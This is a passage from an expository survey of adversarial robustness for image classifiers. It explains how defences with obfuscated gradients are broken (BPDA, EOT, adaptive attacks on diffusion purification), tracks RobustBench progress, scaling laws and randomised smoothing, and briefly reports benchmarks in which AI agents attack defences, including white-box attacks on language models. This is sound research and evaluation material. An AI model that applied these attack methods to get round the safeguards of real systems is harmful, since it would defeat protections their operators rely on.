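Most attacks follow the gradient. A defence that makes the gradient useless stops these attacks, even if adversarial examples still exist just as close to the original images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this effect "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018).

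A defender might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the linear classifier from earlier, which has 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the score's slope is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. But if pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8/255 pushes about 31% of them past a rounding point, and each of those moves by 0.1. The average change is still 0.031 per pixel, so an attacker who changes the pixels in the same directions as before still lowers the score by about 0.96.

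To find those directions, the attacker runs the image through the real defence but ignores the rounding when working backwards. For any preprocessing step g that leaves an image roughly as it was, so that g(x) ≈ x, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Athalye and colleagues named this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If g changes the image by a larger amount, the attacker can replace g with a smooth approximation, again only on the backward pass.

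Randomness can hide gradients too. If a defence shifts or resizes each image at random, the gradient from one run applies only to that run. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). A third group of defences passes the image through a network many times in a loop, which can make the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow too large to use. Attackers can search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so they do not need to calculate gradients through it.

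Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted for the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders had claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but had not proved it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within the maximum perturbation sizes that the defenders had chosen, accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of these and to 9% for a sixth. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, although Athalye and colleagues argue that its basic principle offers no protection. The other two defences, which had usable gradients, were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy.

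Several warning signs could have alerted the designers:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

All of these are impossible if the white-box attack is working properly, since it has more information and more freedom than the alternatives.

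### Adaptive and automatic attacks

By 2020 most designers were trying to attack their own defences, but the thirteen defences mentioned earlier still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

AutoAttack, which appeared a month later, is fully automatic, yet according to Talluri it lowered nearly all the published scores that Croce and Hein checked, often by more than ten percentage points. It is strong partly because it combines attacks that can succeed on different images, even when their overall success rates are similar. But a fixed set of attacks can miss some of a defence's mistakes, so this result does not refute Tramèr and colleagues. MeanSparse, the multi-resolution ensemble and diffusion purification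 all scored well on AutoAttack before someone designed an attack for them.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that other people had trained adversarially and modified them without further training. They reasoned that small variations around a feature's average value say little about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. Before each activation function they inserted an operator that replaces a value a with the average, μ, whenever the two are close:

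output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Here σ is the feature's standard deviation over the training images, and α sets the width of the band. They tried a range of values for α and kept the one that gave the best robustness without lowering clean accuracy. On the best CIFAR-10 network on the public leaderboard, the operator raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to a record 75.28%.

Inside the band the output is constant, so its slope is zero. Amini and colleagues added the operator after training because the zero slope would have interfered with it, but the zero slope also hinders an attacker. RobustBench now lists a second score for the modified network, 73.10%, from Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, which is below the unmodified network's 73.71%. Another MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the same network without MeanSparse.

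The first gap is about 60 images out of 10,000, and all of these scores are upper bounds, so it does not show that MeanSparse does harm. The second gap is over two points and harder to dismiss. The operator could plausibly do some damage, because even a tiny push that moves a value across the edge of the band makes the output jump by ασ. Either way, the apparent gain is gone. An older example on the leaderboard is a network with an added block that solves a differential equation. It scored 71.28% on AutoAttack, but 64.20% after evaluators also tried images made for the plain network inside it. The plain network alone scores 66.56%.

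### The multi-resolution ensemble

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more ambitious defence, inspired by the human eye. The eye constantly makes small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of an object. The network likewise receives four copies of each CIFAR picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts, and changes in contrast and colour.

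They had also noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the activations in the network's earlier layers remain mostly dog-like. They therefore attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the classifiers' scores with a rule they called CrossMax. The rule adjusts the scores to prevent any layer or class from dominating, then uses the third-highest score for each class, so that a large error in one layer cannot determine the answer.

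Without any adversarial training, this defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Light adversarial training raised the scores to about 78% and 51%, well above the records of the time. Attacks on the network also produced image changes that people could interpret, such as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

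Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network again with the official code. They began by testing the original evaluation. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack passed this test only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss showed a surface full of spikes, most of which came from the random changes to the input. They then built a stronger attack in stages:

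| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

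The attack worked much better on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax. CrossMax takes each class's score from a single layer, and that layer can change as the attack proceeds, so the gradient is a poor guide. Images that fooled the averaging copy usually fooled the real model as well.

The figures come from 100 test images, with a standard deviation of two or three points over repeated runs, which is small compared with the drop. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained version that had scored 78%, because neither the model nor its training code was public. Their result shows that the design adds little robustness by itself. It also counts against the hypothesis about meaningful changes, since this network produces them and is still easy to fool.

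In the first version of the attackers' report, each stage of the attack measured its change to the image from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow to several times the limit. Fort found the error. For the corrected version, the attackers saved the final images and used a separate program to check them against the original defence.

### Purification with diffusion models

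Purification tries to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The best-known version, DiffPure (2022), uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure first mixes the image with random noise,

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

and then has the diffusion model remove the noise. In theory the noise drowns out the attacker's small change, and the model restores a natural picture. The method does not require adversarial training, and its designers reported an AutoAttack score of about 71% on CIFAR-10 (*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes 70.64%).

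Attacking diffusion-based purification properly takes a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps, so early evaluators used approximations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, got better gradients by replacing the long denoising process with a shorter one. PGD with averaging and these gradients left DiffPure with 46.84% accuracy, compared with 74.38% using the earlier approximation. AutoAttack, the standard test, was weaker and left 63.60%. GDMP, a related defence, dropped from 75.59% to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient and lowered DiffPure's score slightly further, to 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found both defences weaker than their designers had claimed.

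These tests still underestimated the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, because purification is random and each attempt may give a different result. If each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the system, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out this problem with testing each image only once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found errors in how earlier researchers, including the DiffHammer team, had calculated the gradients. With the errors fixed, only 17.19% of attacked images were classified correctly after all ten purifications, compared with 89.06% of unattacked images, so the randomness of purification alone explains little of the drop.

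Kassis and colleagues suggested classifying several purified copies of an image and taking a majority vote. With this vote, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 39.45%. They then designed another attack to defeat the vote, which spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels so that random noise is less likely to hide them.

| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
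| Original paper, AutoAttack | about 71% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with a shortened denoising process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, PGD with full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten copies | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten copies must be correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth attack, majority vote of 128 copies | 3.13% |

The evaluators used different classifiers and a few hundred images each, so differences of a few points mean little. The smooth attack in the last row also has a different threat model, because it is limited by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of 8/255 per pixel. It reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%, so the last row is not evidence that purification is worse than adversarial training. The 39.45% figure is a fairer comparison, and it is far below the best adversarially trained network's 73.71%.

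The largest correction was to the result for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. Its designers had reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. However, calculating the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software omits by default, so their attack had almost no useful information. Using the right gradient, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% accuracy under a majority vote and 2.73% when every generated copy had to be classified correctly.

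Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which adversarial examples made using one diffusion purifier were tried on eight other purification methods, from simple blurring to DiffPure. With perturbations limited to 4/255, half the usual budget, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifier, which makes the task easier.

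New purifiers continue to appear. *TARO* (2026) reports that its purifier withstands the smooth attack, which reduced two standard purifiers to 0%. An older method in the same test kept 85.41%. TARO's designers measured these results themselves, as MimicDiffusion's designers did with their 92.67%.

### How far the record generalises

Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences not based on adversarial training "all end up broken without exception". This is true of the famous cases, but researchers have re-tested only a small share of published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, while its own search found 1,652 papers that seemed to be about defences. Some of those are false matches and many are variants of adversarial training, but outside researchers have probably never tried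 hard to break most of the others.

Attackers tend to pick defences with surprising claims, which are more likely to be wrong, so the record of broken defences can't provide a failure rate for defences in general. But many of the targets had passed review at leading conferences, and there is no obvious reason why less prominent defences should be better. The record does justify strong suspicion of a new defence that avoids adversarial training and has been tested only by its designers.

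Adversarial training has largely held up, so the failure of other defences does not prove that no defence can succeed. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the lowest figure that RobustBench lists for their method is 44.04%. Nine years of better attacks have lowered the figure by less than two percentage points. The theorems described earlier also allow for classifiers much more robust than this one.

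These failures offer guidance for testing defences. Someone who adds a component to a robust network should attack the network without the component and check whether the same images also fool the whole system. Evaluating a defence that uses randomness requires averaging the gradients and testing each image many times. Zhang and colleagues add that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas and mainly involves applying known techniques until one works.

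### AI agents as evaluators

If breaking defences mostly takes persistence with known techniques, software might be able to do it. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents, language models that can write and run programs, can break defences on their own. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues narrowed the 1,652 papers to 211 definite and varied defences with public code. They then tried to run the code, but could not get most of it working within a few hours. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from an online course on evaluating robustness.

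An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. It breaks the defence if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and extends that attack to PGD.

In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30% respectively. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences, so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on research code.

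Results from the first version suggest why real defences were harder. The best agent at that stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and succeeded with PGD on 11. Old software was a large part of the problem. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that it did not contain. But when a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix, and adaptive evaluation depends most on the ability to do so.

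A score of 100% may be impossible. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained keeps slightly more than half its clean accuracy under the best known attack, so a defence like it would count as unbroken even if the agent did everything right. The threshold also excludes smaller errors, so an agent that reproduced the MeanSparse correction would get no credit for it.

The scores are old for such a fast-moving technology. The newest model in the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest named in the final study's summary is Opus 4, also from 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), newer agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper presents this as a step towards testing defences automatically with attacks that adapt to each one.

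## Progress of adversarial training on standard benchmarks

Adversarial training has largely withstood the attacks that defeated other defences, so its scores are the field's most reliable record of progress. The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at an L∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 73.71% in 2024. About two thirds of that gain came after researchers began adding images to the 50,000 in the training set.

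### What RobustBench accepts and ranks

The RobustBench team accepts only classifiers that its standard attacks can test properly. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude most of the purifiers and randomised defences whose scores later collapsed. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable measurements to accepting every kind of defence. As a result, the leaderboard mostly shows progress within adversarial training.

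Each entry needs a public paper, and the team asks for the model's weights so that it can run AutoAttack itself. The software prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and models are ranked by the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. MeanSparse therefore ranks second on CIFAR-10 despite having the highest AutoAttack score.

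A CIFAR-10 score comes from 10,000 test images, so a score near 70% has a standard error of almost half a percentage point. Small differences between neighbouring entries are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### CIFAR-10 since 2018

These entries from the April 2026 RobustBench ranking show the main steps. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth in layers and the second is its width multiplier.

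| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images instead of extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
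| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row shows Bartoldson and colleagues' model, which still ranked first in April 2026. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their adversarially trained large vision transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They describe this as a gain of 3.9 points over an older leader at 71.07%, but the gain over the 2024 model is about 1.3 points. The RobustBench team had not listed the transformer by April 2026, so the score lacks the leaderboard's independent check. However, the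 model is an ordinary network with standard adversarial training, and nothing in its design would obviously hide its gradients.

The transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. At the usual 50,000 images per epoch, that is 500 million images, the same number as for the 2024 record, but Wu and colleagues drew them from a smaller pool of generated images. A smaller transformer trained for a fifth as long scored 71.31%, so the longer training and larger model account for much of the final result.

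### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Progress on ImageNet has been similar, at the smaller budget of 4/255. In the table that Croce and colleagues maintain, the 2019 entry, a ResNet-50, has 62.56% clean accuracy and 29.22% robust accuracy. The leading entry, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 78.62% and 59.68%. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 76.52% of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, though Swin-L is a much larger network.

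These figures depend somewhat on the test images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for the second-ranked Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 images, while the leaderboard lists 78.92% and 59.56%.

The leaderboard also omits the largest training runs. A giant vision transformer adversarially trained on about a billion web images beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which puts it at roughly 71%.

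CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class, and scores on it are much lower. In the RobustBench ranking, a 2019 entry has 59.23% clean accuracy and 28.42% robust accuracy, while the leader, from 2023, has 75.22% and 42.66%. Wu and colleagues reported 82.45% and 44.07% for their transformer, more than seven points above the leader in clean accuracy but only 1.4 points above it in robust accuracy.

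### The TRADES loss and weight averaging

Mądry and colleagues trained their network only on attacked images. The TRADES loss, introduced in 2019, uses each image in both its original and its attacked form:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x with its label y. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The attacker looks for the change δ that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the original image, and training penalises that movement. A larger β gives stability more weight relative to accuracy on unaltered images.

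In tests by Wu and colleagues, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered a transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy changed little, peaking at 71.31% when β was 3 and falling to 70.69% when β was 6. A larger β does not always increase robustness, and the best value differs between designs. Earlier work had found that 5 was best for WideResNets.

The table above overstates what TRADES contributed. It shows a gain of nine points over the original method with the same type of network. But in 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 53.42% with PGD training and a somewhat wider network, mainly by stopping training earlier.

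Weight averaging is a simpler addition. During training, the computer keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and after each step updates it to

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ

where θ is the current set of weights. Bartoldson and colleagues used τ = 0.995, which makes the copy an average over roughly the last 200 steps. The averaged network is the one they test. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations that each new batch of attacked images causes. The leaderboard has one pair of entries that differ only in this respect, and averaging raised clean accuracy from 90.56% to 91.23% and robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54%.

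### Robust overfitting

Stopping early helps because it limits robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the loss on the training images keeps falling and clean accuracy on test images stays stable, but robust accuracy on test images starts to decline. The network is learning to resist attacks on the training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

Stopping early avoids the decline but also limits how much the network can learn. Training on more images addresses the cause, since a network that rarely sees the same picture twice cannot memorise it. Carmon and colleagues (2019) collected half a million unlabelled photographs and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Later researchers generated new pictures with diffusion models. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call training with such pictures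 arguably the most effective remedy so far.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in a transformer's training data. With none, the transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. A 10% share raised these to 88.89% and 62.63%. Robust accuracy was highest, at 73.77%, with a 90% share, and was 73.56% with generated pictures alone. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on generated pictures, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the generators had learned from real photographs.

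This is surprising, because the diffusion models behind these results learned only from the same 50,000 training photographs. The generated pictures contain no new observations of cats or trucks. Nobody has settled why they help. They may fill the space between the real photographs with plausible images, so that the classifier has to be stable over a larger region. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason they help, and point out that generated pictures tend to be easier to classify than real ones.

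Huang and colleagues also used a diffusion model's internal activations to guide adversarial training. These activations represent what a picture shows, because the model needs that information to remove noise. During training, an extra term in the loss pulls the classifier's activations for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's activations for a slightly noisy version of the original. The diffusion model does not change, and the finished classifier runs without it.

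Guiding adversarial training with a diffusion model raised a transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.35% to 95.13% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt-B network improved from 74.40% to 76.30% clean and from 54.34% to 56.42% robust. As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy pictures. Robust accuracy fell below that of training without any guide, so the guide's training on noisy pictures does not explain the benefit.

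### Larger networks

Larger networks help most when they have enough data. Three leaderboard entries that used the same method and 100 million generated images had robust accuracies of 58.50% for a small ResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. With only the standard training set, a WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%. When the same researchers trained the larger network with extra photographs, it reached 65.87%.

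### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how network size, the number of images and image quality combine. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. For image quality they used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. An FID of zero would mean that the statistics match exactly. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. The formula is

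L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

where L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Image quality, which they define as 1/FID, affects two of the terms:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Here β is an exponent unrelated to the β in TRADES, and ε is not the perturbation budget. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. Lower-quality images raise E′ and make adding more images less useful.

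A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The cost of training, in arithmetic operations, is

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 · N · D

For ordinary language models, the usual multiplier is 6. Part of the difference comes from the ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, which raise the computation per image from about three forward passes to 27. The rest comes from the convolutional network applying each weight at many positions in the image, which takes about 290 operations per weight in each forward pass.

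Take a network with 300 million parameters that trains on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65. The cost is 7,822 × (3 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The three parts of the loss are:

- 0.062 from the limited size of the network,
- 0.075 from the limited number of images, and
- 0.561 that neither can remove.

The total is 0.698, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.4%. The same calculation gives 73.7% for the record network, which has 366 million parameters. That network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack scores are usually about a point lower than PGD scores, so the prediction was accurate to within about a point, even though the run used five times as many images as any run Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit the formula.

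The law can also guide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. When image quality is high, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a tenfold increase in computation calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many images. By this standard, the network that set the 2023 record was too large and was trained on too few images. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, down from 267 million, and raised the score from 70.69% to 71.59%.

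Further gains would take much more computation. Ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the loss that scaling can reduce, which adds about 2.4 points of accuracy in the example above. With unlimited computation and images at an FID of 1.65, accuracy would level off near 84%. With perfect images, the limit would be 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance, about 90% in a small test with people, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is nearly a billion times the computation in the example, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The fitted constants give 88.7% at that point, slightly below the human figure.

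The plateau estimate is much less certain than the prediction for the record network. It extrapolates the curve by about nine orders of magnitude and assumes an image quality that no generator had reached. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a different formula to the same experiments. Its remaining loss of 0.52 would put the plateau at about 87%.

The law also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them. The smaller transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained for just as long, slightly outperformed a WideResNet-70-16 that needs almost twice as much computation per image. A better design or training method could follow a different curve with a different limit. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that substantial progress will need more efficient algorithms and better designs, because scaling alone is impractical.

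### Other budgets and norms

A leaderboard score measures robustness under one norm at one perturbation budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests models at four L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, instead of the usual one, to see how quickly accuracy falls as the allowed perturbation grows. Huang and colleagues also tested networks trained for L∞ 8/255 at a smaller budget and under the L2 norm. All the scores are from AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

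| Network and number of generated images | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, none | 78.58% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 86.62% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 88.38% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million | 89.71% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million | 91.10% | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| The same, guided by a diffusion model | 91.74% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

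Most, but not all, of the progress carries over to the L2 attack. The WideResNet-70-16 is 3.4 points more accurate than the smaller network under the L∞ budget it was trained for, but slightly less accurate under L2. Training it for L2 attacks with the same method raises its accuracy under them by 15 points, to 84.97%. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by half the full range, about 16 times the L∞ limit, and training for L∞ attacks never includes such concentrated changes.

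Some researchers train networks to resist several kinds of attack at once. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate copies of a network for different goals, such as clean accuracy and robustness to attacks under a particular norm, and regularly merges their weights. On ImageNet, this raised a WideResNet-50-2's clean accuracy from 68.46% to 68.70% and increased by 0.95 percentage points the share of images on which it withstood attacks under every norm tested. These gains are small compared with those from more training data.

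Network design can also affect robustness. Transformers and similar networks usually start by cutting the picture into square patches in one step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with several small convolutions. The change increased robustness to the L∞ attacks used in training, and increased it even more for attacks not used in training.

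### Changes that no norm describes

Pixel norms do not cover fog, blur or a change of colour. In the RobustBench team's demonstration, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, and adversarial training seems to make networks more dependent on the broad patterns that fog weakens.

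Fog is an unfavourable case for L∞ models. One of the leading L∞ models of 2021 scored an average of 82.82% over many kinds of corruption, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. But networks designed for such corruptions scored up to 92.78%. On ImageNet, the one L∞ model in the corruption ranking scored 36.09%, slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at 39.48%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models under six kinds of black-box change, including corruptions and shifts in style. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, and the same increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%. Adversarial fine-tuning improved resistance to structural changes but not to changes of colour. Most of these models had ordinary training, so the figures do not contradict the scaling law, in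 which data and size matter about equally.

### Differences between classes, and the cost in clean accuracy

Average robust accuracy can also hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and that deer suffered an especially large drop under L∞ attacks but not under L2. More robust models had a smaller spread relative to their average, which is encouraging, though part of the decrease comes from dividing by a higher average. Models trained with MART were more uneven across classes than others of similar robustness.

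Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered images much less than it used to. In 2018, the robust CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary network on the leaderboard. The 2024 record holder misclassifies 6.3%, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues misclassifies 4.2%. But the ordinary network on the leaderboard is small and was trained without generated images, and the best ordinary classifiers make almost no errors on CIFAR-10.

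In like-for-like comparisons, gains in robustness usually still come with some loss of clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that makes adversarially trained networks more robust, and reports a modest loss of clean accuracy as a common trade-off. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, one system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one has 85.21% clean accuracy, ten points more than the leader, but its robust accuracy is 38.72%, about four points less. More data and longer training have improved clean and robust accuracy together, which suggests that much of the early loss came from the training method, as Yang and colleagues argued. However, the best results so far do not show that the loss can be eliminated.

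## Guarantees proved for individual images

Testing a model with attacks gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof about a particular image, so it holds against every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented.

The linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier is easy to certify. An L∞ change of size ε lowers its score by at most 30.72ε, so if an image scores +0.5, no change smaller than 0.5/30.72, or about 4.15/255, can turn "cat" into "dog". Deep networks have no such formula. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may resist every small change without anyone being able to prove it, whereas a linear classifier can always be certified, even if the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Exact verification takes too long for large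 networks, so researchers either accept conservative bounds or build classifiers that are easier to analyse.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one that comes with certificates. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
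2. Run the base classifier on each copy and take a vote. The most common class is the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Bound the vote. A finite number of copies gives only an estimate of the winner's true share, so calculate a lower limit, p, that the true share almost certainly exceeds.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer within an L2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If p is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

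The formula comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which tightened guarantees by two earlier groups. Its experiments used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely winning class and 100,000 new ones to bound that class's share. For each image, the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%, which allows for about ten wrong certificates in a test set of 10,000.

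The proof considers what an attacker can do to the vote. Adding a change δ to the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot shift much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that case the winner's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

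where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change. The share reaches one half exactly when that length equals R. The proof uses nothing about the base classifier except its vote, so the network can have any design and any size. With only this information, no larger radius is possible, since for any longer change some base classifier with the same vote would give a different answer.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 99%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. A change of length 0.5 can reduce the vote to no lower than 91%. The radius also depends heavily on the number of copies. If 99 out of 100 copies vote for "cat", the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is only about 91%, and the radius shrinks to 0.67. If 99,000 out of 100,000 do, the radius is just under 1.15. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

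### From an L2 radius to an L∞ budget

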